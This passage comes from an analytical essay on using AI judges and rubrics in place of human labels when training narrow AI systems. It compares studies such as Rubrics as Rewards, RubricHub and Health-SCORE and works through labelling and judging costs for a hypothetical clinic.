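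Shah and colleagues attribute the change to better notes, which scored close to the maximum and so were harder to tell apart, and to improvements in the model's rubrics. The second reason is doubtful because their cost figures include only one model-written rubric per case, which suggests the rubrics did not change between versions. A safer reading is that the model did worse than a second clinician when the notes varied widely in quality, and about as well once nearly all of them were decent. The first result matters more for reinforcement learning, because a policy's drafts vary widely early in training.

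The study used rubrics only for testing, and the company that makes Hyperscribe paid for it. Still, its cost figures show why developers want a model to write rubrics. A clinician's rubric took 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50, while o3 produced one for about two cents.

Developers also give a model detailed instructions for writing a training rubric. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) requires criteria that a judge can decide separately. The rubric must also distinguish between drafts that are all broadly acceptable, and most criteria should not be ones that every draft will pass after a little training. The last two requirements follow from how GRPO works. If every draft passes "uses plain words", that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cannot affect what the policy learns.

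### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data-labelling company Scale AI tested whether rubrics could be used to train a language model in medicine and science. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. For each question, a larger model wrote a rubric after seeing a reference answer. The researchers told it to write 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough for a reader with no medical knowledge to check. The model being trained then wrote 16 answers to each question, and gpt-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, judged them.

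Their most informative comparison used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. They trained one policy on the physicians' rubrics and another on model-written ones, using about 3,500 conversations for training and holding out 1,000 for testing. The scores below show how well each policy met the physicians' criteria on the test conversations.

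| How the policy learned | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a plain score | 23.9% |
| Judge scores the answer against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

The best result added a rubric and a reference answer to the plain setup, and the table allows a rough estimate of what each contributed. The rubric alone raised the score by 8.1 points, and the reference answer alone raised it by 7.8. Together they raised it by 12.0, less than the combined 15.9, so their benefits partly overlap, since both show the judge what a good answer to the particular question contains.

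When the model had a reference answer, its rubrics did at least as well as the physicians'. Gunjal and colleagues give no margins of error, so the 1.1-point difference is little reason to think the model's rubrics were better. But the physicians' rubrics had an advantage, because the rubrics used for scoring the test came from the same project and had the same style. They still did not score higher, which supports the claim that a model can write the rubrics.

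Comparing the rubric-trained policies with the others is less straightforward. HealthBench scores answers with checklists, which the rubric-trained policies had been trained to satisfy. The same model, gpt-4o-mini, also supplied the rewards during training and graded the finished policies. A policy that had learned which phrasings gpt-4o-mini accepts would have scored better for that reason alone, even though the final grading used physicians' criteria. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, are somewhat reassuring because scores there don't depend on satisfying a checklist. The policy trained on science rubrics did up to 7% better on it, in relative terms, than one trained on plain scores.

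The weights mattered less than one would expect from the formula. In another set of runs, a policy trained on complete rubrics scored 37.2%, and one trained on the same rubrics without the labels "essential", "important" and "optional" scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. On this test, having many criteria helped, but labeling their importance did not. In the main experiments, the single overall rating also did better than the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, though easier to interpret.

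Rubrics helped the smallest judge most. When judges gave a plain score, replacing gpt-4o-mini with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge lowered the finished policy's score from 25.3% to 22.0%. With rubrics, the drop was only from 27.9% to 26.7%. A 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing from rubrics, so the benefit did not grow steadily as judges got smaller. The result for the smallest judge still makes sense, because a weak model may be unable to work out how much bicarbonate to give a patient but can check whether an answer recommends "about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours".

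### Reference answers

That bicarbonate figure comes from a rubric in the study's medical dataset that shows how expert knowledge still entered the training. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents), explains that doctors begin with a partial one, and recommends about 150 mEq. The model turned this answer into seven criteria. The two most heavily weighted require the formula and the 150 mEq recommendation, respectively.

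The model helped by breaking a paragraph into separate points, ranking them and phrasing each so that a weak judge could check it. But the recommended dose came from the reference answer. If the reference answer had been wrong, the rubric would have rewarded the mistake, and the policy would have learned to repeat it.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared models that wrote rubrics without reference answers. Policies trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2%, and those trained on rubrics by o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 32.4%. Rubrics by Qwen models led to scores of 32.7% (72 billion parameters), 31.1% (32 billion) and 31.9% (7 billion). Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised the score of policies trained on its rubrics by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of these writers.

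The model replaced the person who writes the rubric, but it still relied on people who knew the answers. The saving therefore depends on whether those answers have already been written. HealthBench came with answers that clinicians had approved, but paying clinicians to write thousands of new ones could cost as much as paying them to write rubrics.

The clinic is in a better position than most because its nurses have been answering patients for years, and each reply could serve as a reference answer, subject to patients' privacy. But the replies will vary in quality. A nurse who had the chart open may have seen that the patient's kidneys were healthy and not asked about them. A rubric based on that reply would not require the question either, and the policy would learn to omit it for patients whose charts it cannot see. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric writer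 partly allow for this by describing the reference as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive".

Existing rubrics can supply expert knowledge too. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones for HealthBench questions and found that the model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions produced the closest match. At the clinic, nurses might write rubrics for a few hundred common questions, which a model would then adapt to new ones.

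### RubricHub and the replacement of the expert

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to replace experts with several capable models, which produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction-following. Medical and writing questions averaged more than 30 criteria each.

In the first stage, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, independently write criteria for a question. Each model looks at a sample answer from a model, which keeps the criteria close to what real answers contain, and follows a list of principles, such as testing only one thing per criterion. The second stage merges their lists, removing duplicates and settling conflicts. In the third stage, a model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. In the clinic, it might add "explains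 why kidney problems matter" to a list that already includes "asks about kidney problems".

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model twice the size of the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, on medical rubrics from successive versions of the procedure. The base model scored 22.8 on HealthBench before this training. Training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote directly, with none of the three stages, raised the score to 60.9. Adding the sample answers and principles raised it to 63.8, merging several models' lists to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria to 66.2.

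They also used their own procedure to rewrite the rubrics for the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. A policy trained on the original rubrics scored 47.7, and one trained on the new rubrics scored 62.1. The three-stage procedure probably explains only part of the gain. GPT-4o wrote the original rubrics, while models released more than a year later wrote the new ones, and GPT-5.1 had reached 60.9 by writing rubrics directly. That score came from a different set of questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better rubric-writing models mattered more than the procedure.

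This differs from the earlier pattern, where a reference answer helped more than a better writer. The writers Gunjal and colleagues compared were all weaker than GPT-5.1. A strong enough writer can apparently supply the knowledge that used to come from a clinician's answer. RubricHub needed no new answers from physicians, although the final test still used physicians' rubrics. But this also supports premise 3, because the developer saved on experts by relying on some of the most capable general models of the time.

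For its best result, the team fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning on 30,000 answers written by GPT-5.1 and selected using the rubrics, a form of distillation. The policy then scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. This does not mean that the 14-billion-parameter model knows more than GPT-5, since a policy trained the same way on science questions scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with GPT-5's 85.7. Rubric training taught the policies what to include in an answer but much less of the knowledge needed to solve hard problems.

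Neither team benefited from criteria that describe mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues called them pitfalls and found that removing them made no difference. In RubricHub, adding penalties for mistakes lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. This is a problem for a clinic, where avoiding dangerous advice matters more than completeness. The nurses could rephrase "recommends more than the maximum dose" as "keeps any dose within the maximum", but they cannot list every dangerous sentence a model might write.

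### One rubric for a whole task

Each of these rubrics applies to only one question. At the 17.7 minutes per rubric that Shah and colleagues measured, clinicians would need more than 1,000 hours to write rubrics for 3,500 training questions. *Writer-R1* (2026) points out that a rubric stays the same for every answer the policy writes to a question, so the developer recovers some of this time through reuse. A single rubric for the whole task would save far more time.

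Gunjal and colleagues tested a general rubric that required responses to be correct, complete, concise and practically helpful. A policy trained on it did worse than those trained on question-specific rubrics. They argue that the general criteria missed what each question required and the mistakes responses tended to make. General rubrics take less work to write, but they also need a more knowledgeable judge. To decide whether an answer about bicarbonate is "correct", for example, the judge has to know the dose, which a question-specific rubric supplies.

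Four criteria may be too few. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) looked for a middle course. They took physicians' criteria from HealthBench's tasks on health data and grouped those that expressed the same idea, with experts checking the groups. This left 29 reusable criteria. One of them, for example, covers both inventing a laboratory result and misreporting a symptom, since either way the answer departs from the evidence. A language model picks the criteria that apply to each question.

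When Yang and colleagues tested the trained models against the physicians' original rubrics, this approach beat both general criteria and rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for each question without a reference answer. It was competitive with training on the physicians' question-specific rubrics. Selecting criteria for each question mattered, especially for the smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 out of 1 with selected criteria but only 0.051 when all 29 were applied to every question, probably because many were irrelevant. A 32-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from 0.416 to 0.279.

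The 29 criteria were based on thousands that physicians had already written. Yang and colleagues describe their method as a way to reuse expert supervision many times rather than remove the need for it. This could suit narrow systems, because a hundred clinics with similar drafting systems could share one list. It would help little in a field where nobody has written the first few thousand criteria.

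Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard wanted to train a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to rewrite a user's question into a better search query. An expert graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained the grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: whether the query keeps the user's intent (0.35), keeps the important names and dates (0.25), is specific (0.25) and is cleanly written (0.15). They checked that a judge applying this rubric ranked good queries above bad ones, as the expert had, and then used the judge for every question in training.

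The rubric supplied only part of the reward, and the rest came from a program that checked whether the search had found passages containing the known answer. With the program's reward alone, a passage containing the answer appeared in the top three results for 71.9% of questions, the same as when the system searched for the user's question without rewriting it. Adding the rubric raised the figure to 74.0%. Two judges from other model families, neither used in training, also gave higher marks to answers based on the new search results.

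This small gain does not yet show that 100 expert grades can replace thousands in a specialist field. Bansal and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, and used a general rubric in place of a financial one. The program's part of the reward also depended on known answers, which many narrow tasks lack.

The experiment helps show when one rubric is enough. A good search query keeps the user's intent and the important names, whatever the topic, and a judge can check both by comparing the query with the question. Replies to patients differ more. The criteria "uses plain words" and "asks about anything that would change the advice" apply to all of them, but only a judge with medical knowledge can tell that kidney problems would change the advice on ibuprofen.

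A task of this kind may need both general and specific criteria. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns systems that operate software through its screens, uses one rubric for each category of task and lets a model add up to two criteria for the particular instruction. Each addition must be based on something explicit in the instruction, and the model adds none if it finds nothing reliable. For the clinic, nurses could write separate rubrics for categories such as medicines and test results, and check each against a few dozen graded replies. A model would then add a line about kidneys when the question mentions ibuprofen. But a patient's question rarely mentions the condition that makes a medicine dangerous for her, so that line would have to come from a nurse's earlier reply or from a model that can already link ibuprofen to kidney risk.

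## What feedback costs for one task and for a hundred

Premise 1 is that human labels cost too much to buy again for every narrow system, and premise 2 is that AI feedback is much cheaper. The price of a label isn't enough to judge either premise, because a clinic that replaced its nurses' labels with a model's would still have to pay for some of the nurses' time.

### Fixed and growing costs

Before anyone labels anything, someone has to describe the task, which means deciding what a good draft is and how to treat awkward cases. Someone may also have to write a rubric, collect a gold set and compare the judge with it. This work costs the same whether the clinic goes on to buy a thousand labels or a million. The rest of the cost grows with the number of labels or judge calls:

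$$C = \underbrace{D + nh + V}_{\text{fixed}} + \underbrace{pN}_{\text{grows}}$$

*D* is the cost of describing the task and writing any general rubric. *n* is the number of gold labels, *h* is the price of each, and *V* is the cost of checking the judge against them. *N* is the number of training labels or judge calls, and *p* is the price of each.

Suppose a nurse costs the clinic $60 an hour and takes three minutes to compare two drafts, so a label costs $3. The clinic spends $1,200 on describing the task and checking labels, and $600 on 200 gold labels, which it needs anyway to test the finished system. If nurses also supply 5,000 training labels for $15,000, the total is $16,800. If a model supplies them at six cents each, they cost $300 and the total is $2,100. Making the training labels 50 times cheaper therefore makes the whole task only eight times cheaper. Cutting the model's price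 to a tenth of a cent per label would save less than $300 more.

The fixed cost applies to each task, so a developer with a hundred tasks pays it a hundred times, unless some of the tasks are similar enough to share a rubric or a gold set.

*N* depends on the training method. A developer who trains a reward model buys a batch of labels once, perhaps with top-ups. With rubrics or direct RLAIF, the judge has to read every rollout, so

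$$N = \text{questions} \times \text{rollouts per question} \times \text{passes} \times \text{calls per rollout}$$

where a pass is one run through all the training questions. This number can reach the millions, so a very low price per call does not guarantee a small bill.

### Labels bought once

Lee and colleagues claimed that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, based on 2023 estimates of about $0.06 for a model to compare two summaries and $0.67 for a person to do it. Those prices are out of date, and a current model can label a short text for much less than $0.06.

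*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI labels on a new task, which was to train a small classifier to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

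On those figures, the human labels cost nearly 80 times as much per comment. But some comments had three or six readers, and each human judgement cost only about five cents, so the ratio per judgement is just under 50.

The team then trained four small language models as classifiers and tested them on comments with trusted human labels. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

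| Training labels | Labelling cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowdworkers | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's labels were clearly better than the human ones for one classifier and about as good for the other three. Buying six times as many GPT-5.2 labels improved three of the four classifiers and made one worse. Even this larger batch cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels.

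These are classifiers, not policies, but they learn from labels much as a reward model does, so the result is good evidence that cheap labels can be adequate for a task like this one. It is weaker evidence about specialist tasks, because the humans were crowdworkers and the comments had a median length of 14 words.

Some of the money saved on labeling may also have to be spent later. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more confident when they were wrong. They assigned a probability above 90% to 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that has people review only the comments the classifier is unsure about would therefore miss more mistakes.

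A second study found a much smaller price difference. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had people and a model label sentences from German restaurant reviews by topic, such as food or service, and by whether the opinion was favourable. In a harder version of the task, the labellers also had to mark the exact words that named the thing reviewed.

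Paying three crowdworkers to label a sentence cost £0.41, or about $0.55 at the exchange rate Hakimi and colleagues used. Donhauser and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36 per sentence, only a third less. A model running on the developer's own hardware would cost at most about $0.0025 per sentence, less than a two-hundredth of the crowdworker price.

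They assumed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which companies charge for language models) for each sentence about a restaurant. The number is high because their procedure puts 30 solved examples in the prompt and runs the model five times, taking a majority vote.

The AI labels came from Gemma 3 27B, a cheap open model. On the easier version, the source of the labels made little difference. On the harder version, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 65.5 out of 100 after training on crowdworkers' labels, 66.2 on Gemma's, 69.3 on students' and 71.5 on an expert's. Three other systems also did better with Gemma's labels than with crowdworkers', but across all the systems only the gap between students and crowdworkers was statistically significant.

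The cheap labels were at least a fair substitute for crowd labels, but expert labels were usually better. Donhauser and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 Pro's labels, so the study doesn't show whether paying 144 times as much would have produced labels as good as the experts'.

### Why the saving varies

A human label costs the labeller's time multiplied by their wage, and an AI label costs the number of tokens multiplied by the price of a token. The two studies differ mainly in the cost of an AI label. Hakimi and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 once, with a short comment and two yes-or-no questions. The $0.36 estimate is based on a much more expensive model and a long prompt.

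A long item takes both a person and a model longer to read, so its length affects the saving less than one might expect. But a person reads the guidelines once and then labels hundreds of sentences, while the model has to process its instructions and examples again for every sentence. The model's advantage is therefore smallest when the item is short and the instructions are long, though developers can shorten the prompt to reduce the cost.

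The wage matters more. The crowdworkers in both studies earned £9 an hour, and those in the hate-speech study took about ten seconds per comment. A medical specialist can cost up to $500 an hour, or about $42 for five minutes. GPT-5.2 Pro at $0.36 would save almost nothing compared with a crowdworker, but would cost less than a hundredth as much as those five minutes of a specialist's time. The claim about price in premise 2 is therefore best supported where human labels are most expensive, but that is also where there is the least evidence about the quality of AI labels.

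### A judge that reads every rollout

*Autorubric* reports that judging a small reinforcement learning run cost about $12. The run trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to follow complicated instructions. Gemini 3 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, checked the Qwen model's outputs against an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt. Training took 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. That makes 12,800 rollouts, so judging cost roughly a tenth of a cent per rollout.

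This small expense led to a small improvement. The average rubric score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but those prompts were also used to pick the best of ten checkpoints. When another judge graded fresh outputs from both models, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be due to chance.

The $12 also leaves out the rubrics, which experts had already curated for each of the roughly 320 training prompts. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 in Shah and colleagues' study, so 320 would cost about $9,400. Rubrics for non-medical instructions are probably quicker to write, but even at a tenth of the price they would cost far more than the judging. Model-written rubrics cost two cents each in the same study, so the whole set would cost less than $7.

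Larger runs need many more calls. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained policies on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with 16 rollouts per question and five passes. Even though the judge checked all of a rollout's criteria in one call, training took about 1.0 million calls for 12,519 medical questions and 1.6 million for 19,806 science questions. Rezaei and colleagues describe judge calls as the dominant cost of this kind of training.

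For a task with 20,000 questions and the same settings, one pass produces 320,000 rollouts and five passes produce 1.6 million. If the judge checks each criterion in a separate call and rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria, the five passes need between 11 million and 32 million calls. These would cost about $1,400 to $4,000 at the price per criterion implied by the $12 run. Checking all the criteria in a single call should cost less, because the judge would read each answer once instead of 7 to 20 times.

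That estimate assumes a cheap judge and answers of moderate length. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of a harder kind of judging. They tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating software and websites. The judge reads a record of the agent's thoughts and actions, looks at the last few screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed the task. Some records run to 100 steps.

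Judging each of the 1,019 records one time cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or about ten and four cents per verdict. If a training run needed 1.6 million such verdicts, the judging alone would cost about $157,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 or $71,000 with GPT-5.5.

A cheaper judge may be good enough if most cases are easy. On the full set, Sun and colleagues found that one judge was only about 3 percentage points less accurate than another that cost 42 times as much. But on 284 hard cases, the best judge costing less than $3 for the full set was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. A majority vote of three top judges cost several times as much as the best single judge and was only about one point more accurate.

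Human verdicts on these records cost much more. The trusted labels took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per record, because three people read each one and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Even at a crowdworker's £9 an hour, that would be more than $9 per record. At ten cents, a strong model is therefore cheap enough to label a few thousand records but can still be too expensive to judge every rollout.

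Developers can avoid those calls by training a cheaper judge, as Sun and colleagues did, or by using the rubric differently. Rezaei and colleagues noticed that a model scores much better when it is given the rubric before answering. On RubricHub questions, the improvement was 31 to 46 points out of 100. They therefore used two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, answers without the rubric, while the other has the rubric and gives its own probabilities for the next word at every point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the other copy's.

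This method needs one rollout per question per pass and no judge calls during training. That removes the growing cost of judge calls, but every training question still needs a rubric. Across four models and two tests in each field, the method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science. Ordinary rubric training with gpt-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. These differences are too small to show that either method is better, and a stronger judge sometimes gave better results than both.

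### The human work that remains

Describing a task is harder to automate than labelling, partly because developers often discover what they mean only when people try to apply their instructions. Hakimi and colleagues first asked their labellers a single question, whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and the labellers agreed only a little more often than chance would predict. Agreement improved when the researchers asked separately whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. The same change helped when GPT-5.2 did the labelling. With 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on its answers to the two questions scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher than those trained on its answers to the single question.

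In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) found a fault in his instructions that he would have missed had he looked only at accuracy scores. He asked 73 people and more than 40 model configurations whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to anyone of a certain kind, or to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators. Crowdworkers earned £15 an hour for about 48 comments, or 31 pence per comment, so a developer looking only at price and accuracy would have dropped the crowdworkers.

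The instructions classed words such as "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people chose the generic category instead. Their comments showed that they did so because the instructions also called statements about all members of a group generic. Hartmann revised his categories as a result. He observes that models tend to follow instructions even when they are inconsistent, whereas people often try to work out the logic behind them.

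A clinic could have the same problem if its guidelines say that every draft should recommend seeing a doctor. A model applying them will give high scores to drafts that do so, even when the patient only wants to know the opening hours. A nurse would probably object after reading a few of these drafts. The first few hundred human labels are therefore useful beyond training, because the people who supply them also test the task description.

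The clinic also has to make sure that its gold labels come from people who know the subject. In Hartmann's study, crowdworkers who reported expertise in English language on the recruitment platform scored 68.5%, no better than the 69.0% scored by those who didn't. Seven local students chosen for their results in linguistics scored 80.8%, but the group was too small for the difference from the crowdworkers to be statistically significant.

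Specialists are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) calculates the cost of checking a judge by multiplying the number of labels by the time each takes and the specialist's hourly rate. Its medical example assumes five minutes per label at $500 an hour, so a check with 50 labels costs $2,083.

Their method tries to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing more carefully which items people label. Several other language models first score all the items, at little cost. The program then draws 20 random subsets and selects the one in which the judge agrees with the other models about as much as it does across all the items. The specialists then label only that subset. In the medical example, 25 labels chosen this way estimated the judge's agreement with people as accurately as 50 chosen at random, saving $1,041.67.

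Across the tests, the method needed about a third fewer labels on average. But it beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials, so a clinic that checks its judge once would often do as well with a random sample. The method is more useful to a company with many judges to check, which can expect the average saving.

Small gold sets also miss rare mistakes, however well the developer chooses them to estimate overall agreement. A judge that is wrong on 6% of the clinic's questions has a probability of

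$$0.94^{50} \approx 4.5\%$$

of getting 50 random ones all right. If kidney disease matters in 2% of questions, a random set of 50 will contain one such question on average, which is too few to say anything about how the judge handles them. The clinic would need a larger set, or one that deliberately includes more of the dangerous cases.

### A hundred tasks

A company might instead want to build 100 narrow systems, each for a different task. In this first example, every system needs 5,000 labels, ordinary readers can supply them, and labels for one task are no use for another. The table leaves out fixed costs for now and applies the two human prices and the two AI prices from the summary and hate-speech studies.

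| Source of labels | Price per label | One task | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, short comments | $0.083 | $415 | $41,500 |
| Human labellers, summaries (2023) | $0.67 | $3,350 | $335,000 |
| GPT-5.2, short comments | $0.001 | $5 | $500 |
| AI labels, summaries (2023) | $0.06 | $300 | $30,000 |

On these assumptions, premise 1 is false. AI labels are much cheaper, but human labels are still affordable. For a single task, human labels cost at most a few thousand dollars. For 100 tasks, a company able to develop and maintain that many AI systems could probably afford $41,500, and perhaps $335,000.

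The conclusion depends on the number of labels. Lee and colleagues used about 92,000 comparisons to train their summariser. If every task needed that many, human labels would cost about $7,600 to $62,000 per task and $760,000 to $6.2 million for all 100. AI labels for all 100 would cost $9,200 to $552,000. Many companies could afford human labels for one important product but not for a hundred minor ones.

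The training method can also change the comparison. If each of the 100 systems uses the rubric training described above, with 20,000 questions and a separate call for each criterion, judging costs $140,000 to $400,000 in total. At most of the prices in the table, 5,000 crowd labels per task would cost less. The judge gives fresh feedback on 1.6 million rollouts per task, however, while the crowd labels need a reward model to extend them to new rollouts. Still, a developer who calls a judge on every rollout should not expect the eightyfold saving from the hate-speech study.

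The second example still uses 5,000 AI labels per task, but the tasks need specialists. Each task has a gold set of 200 labels, and each label takes a specialist five minutes at $500 an hour. The gold set then costs about $8,300 per task, or $833,000 for all 100. The AI labels still cost between $500 and $30,000 in total, so they make up less than 4% of the bill. With 50 gold labels per task, the specialists would still cost $208,000.

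In this example, cheaper AI labels would save the company almost nothing. It could save more by finding tasks that can share gold labels, or by using less expensive specialists for cases that do not need an oncologist. Yang and colleagues' list of 29 reusable health criteria suggests that related tasks can share at least part of a rubric.

AI feedback would still save the company a great deal. If specialists supplied all 5,000 labels, the cost would be about $208,000 per task and $20.8 million for 100 tasks, even if 200 of the labels for each task doubled as its gold set. With AI feedback, the total for 100 tasks is between $834,000 and $863,000, about one twenty-fifth as much. That is close to the reduction in specialist labels, from 5,000 per task without a judge to 200 with one, so even a free judge could not save much more.

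### When human labels are the main expense

Labels are only part of the cost of building a narrow system. Public figures for the compute and engineering costs of such small training runs appear to be rare, and Hakimi and colleagues left the cost of designing the task out of their comparison. For everyday tasks, a rough assumption is enough. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends one 40-hour week on each system, engineering costs $4,000 per task, which is more than the cost of the 5,000 human labels in the first example. Replacing the crowdworkers would then cut the combined cost of labels and engineering by at most 46%, and by less than 10% at the lower human price.

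Human labels were therefore probably never the main obstacle to narrow systems for tasks such as sorting comments, where an untrained reader can decide in seconds and a few thousand labels are enough. They are a serious obstacle when each judgement needs an expensive specialist, as in the $208,000 medical task, or takes a long time. At 47 minutes each, 5,000 verdicts on computer-use records would take more than 3,900 hours. Labelling can also become too expensive when a task needs a very large number of labels, or new ones every time the policy changes.

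Premise 1 holds for those tasks, and AI feedback cuts their cost substantially. A specialist system that needed $208,000 of labels now needs about $8,300 of specialist time, plus the cost of the AI labels. Few two-person clinics could pay an oncologist even that much, but the clinic in the first calculation needs only nurses, and its 200 gold labels cost $600.

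## Whether the judge must be a capable general model

Premise 3 is that feedback good enough to replace human labels requires a capable general model. A general model has trained on broad data and can attempt many tasks from instructions alone, while a capable one does those tasks well. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, is general but weak. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it judged whether answers to science questions met individual rubric criteria. Its verdicts matched GPT-4o's only 59% of the time, mainly because it accepted answers that GPT-4o rejected.

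The critic's argument needs a judge that is both capable and general. People who prefer narrow systems worry about powerful general agents, so a model that can barely mark science homework would not support the argument. Neither would a judge that is excellent at one task but can't do anything else.

What counts as a capable model also changes over time. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models of 2024, but on the computer-use records that Sun and colleagues collected, it was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5-mini, a small model from the following year. The clinic's judge only has to meet a fixed standard, so if a 2024 model marks the clinic's drafts well enough, the clinic does not need to replace it whenever a better model is released.

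### Four degrees of reliance

The phrase "only by relying on a capable general model" means different things depending on whether developers use the model heavily or hardly at all.

| Degree of reliance | What the capable model does | Examples | If developers lose access to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous judging | Scores every rollout | Direct RLAIF, most rubric training | Training stops |
| One-time labelling | Labels a batch of outputs, which then train a small judge | RLAIF with a reward model | Training continues until the small judge needs new labels |
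| One-time writing | Writes a rubric or a scoring program | Model-written rubrics, reward code | Training continues until the task changes |
| None | Nothing | Human labels, hand-written tests | Nothing changes |

Some methods rely on capable models to different degrees at different stages. In RubricHub, capable models wrote each rubric once, but a judge still had to apply it to every rollout. A model-written rubric therefore reduces reliance on capable models only if a weak judge can apply it, whereas a scoring program needs no judge.

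The word "only" makes this a claim about alternatives, so a developer who uses GPT-5 as a judge for convenience has not shown that she needs it. For continuous judging, the critic has to show that no weaker judge could score the rollouts well enough. For one-time labelling, the critic has to show that the developer could not have afforded to pay people for the same labels, and for one-time writing, that no expert could have written the rubric or program at a reasonable cost. The claim gets harder to defend as the capable model does less, because writing one rubric is far easier for a person than giving a million verdicts.

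### When judging is easier than doing

If Leike and colleagues were right that judging is often easier than doing, a judge can be less capable than the model it trains. For example, a clinic receptionist who could not write a safe reply about ibuprofen could still use a checklist to see whether a draft asks about kidney problems.

The receptionist succeeds because the checklist contains the medical knowledge. Checking citations is similar, since the judge can compare a claim with the page it cites. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this task in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They produced a long report on 25 topics, from black holes to sourdough, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum, but the calculus textbook it cites says it is infinite, a contradiction that a judge can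 spot without being able to do calculus.

For each of 624 claims, the judge decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. A program checked whether the link worked, without using a model. Leung and colleagues compared the verdicts with labels that six models had drafted and a person had reviewed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

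GPT-5-mini had the highest kappa on relevance, 0.636. Claude Opus 4.6, which cost over 20 times as much, reached 0.551, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.322. On factual support, Opus had the highest kappa, 0.701, and GPT-5-mini had 0.649, but the margins of error on F1, the study's main measure, overlapped for all eight models. Expensive models did not do better on the hard cases either. On the claims where the six labelling models had disagreed about factual support, Opus had an F1 of 0.672, compared with 0.780 for the much cheaper GPT-5.4-mini.

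GPT-5-mini's F1 score for relevance was 0.908, only slightly above the 0.885 that a judge would have scored by approving every citation, since about 79% of them were relevant. Six of the eight models scored below 0.885. GPT-5-mini and Opus had also helped to draft the labels, which may have inflated their scores. The study used a single document and did not train a policy.

Even taken at face value, these results show that a citation judge need not be among the most expensive models, but not that a weak model would suffice. Although GPT-5-mini is cheap, it is a general model that outperformed GPT-4o on Sun and colleagues' records.

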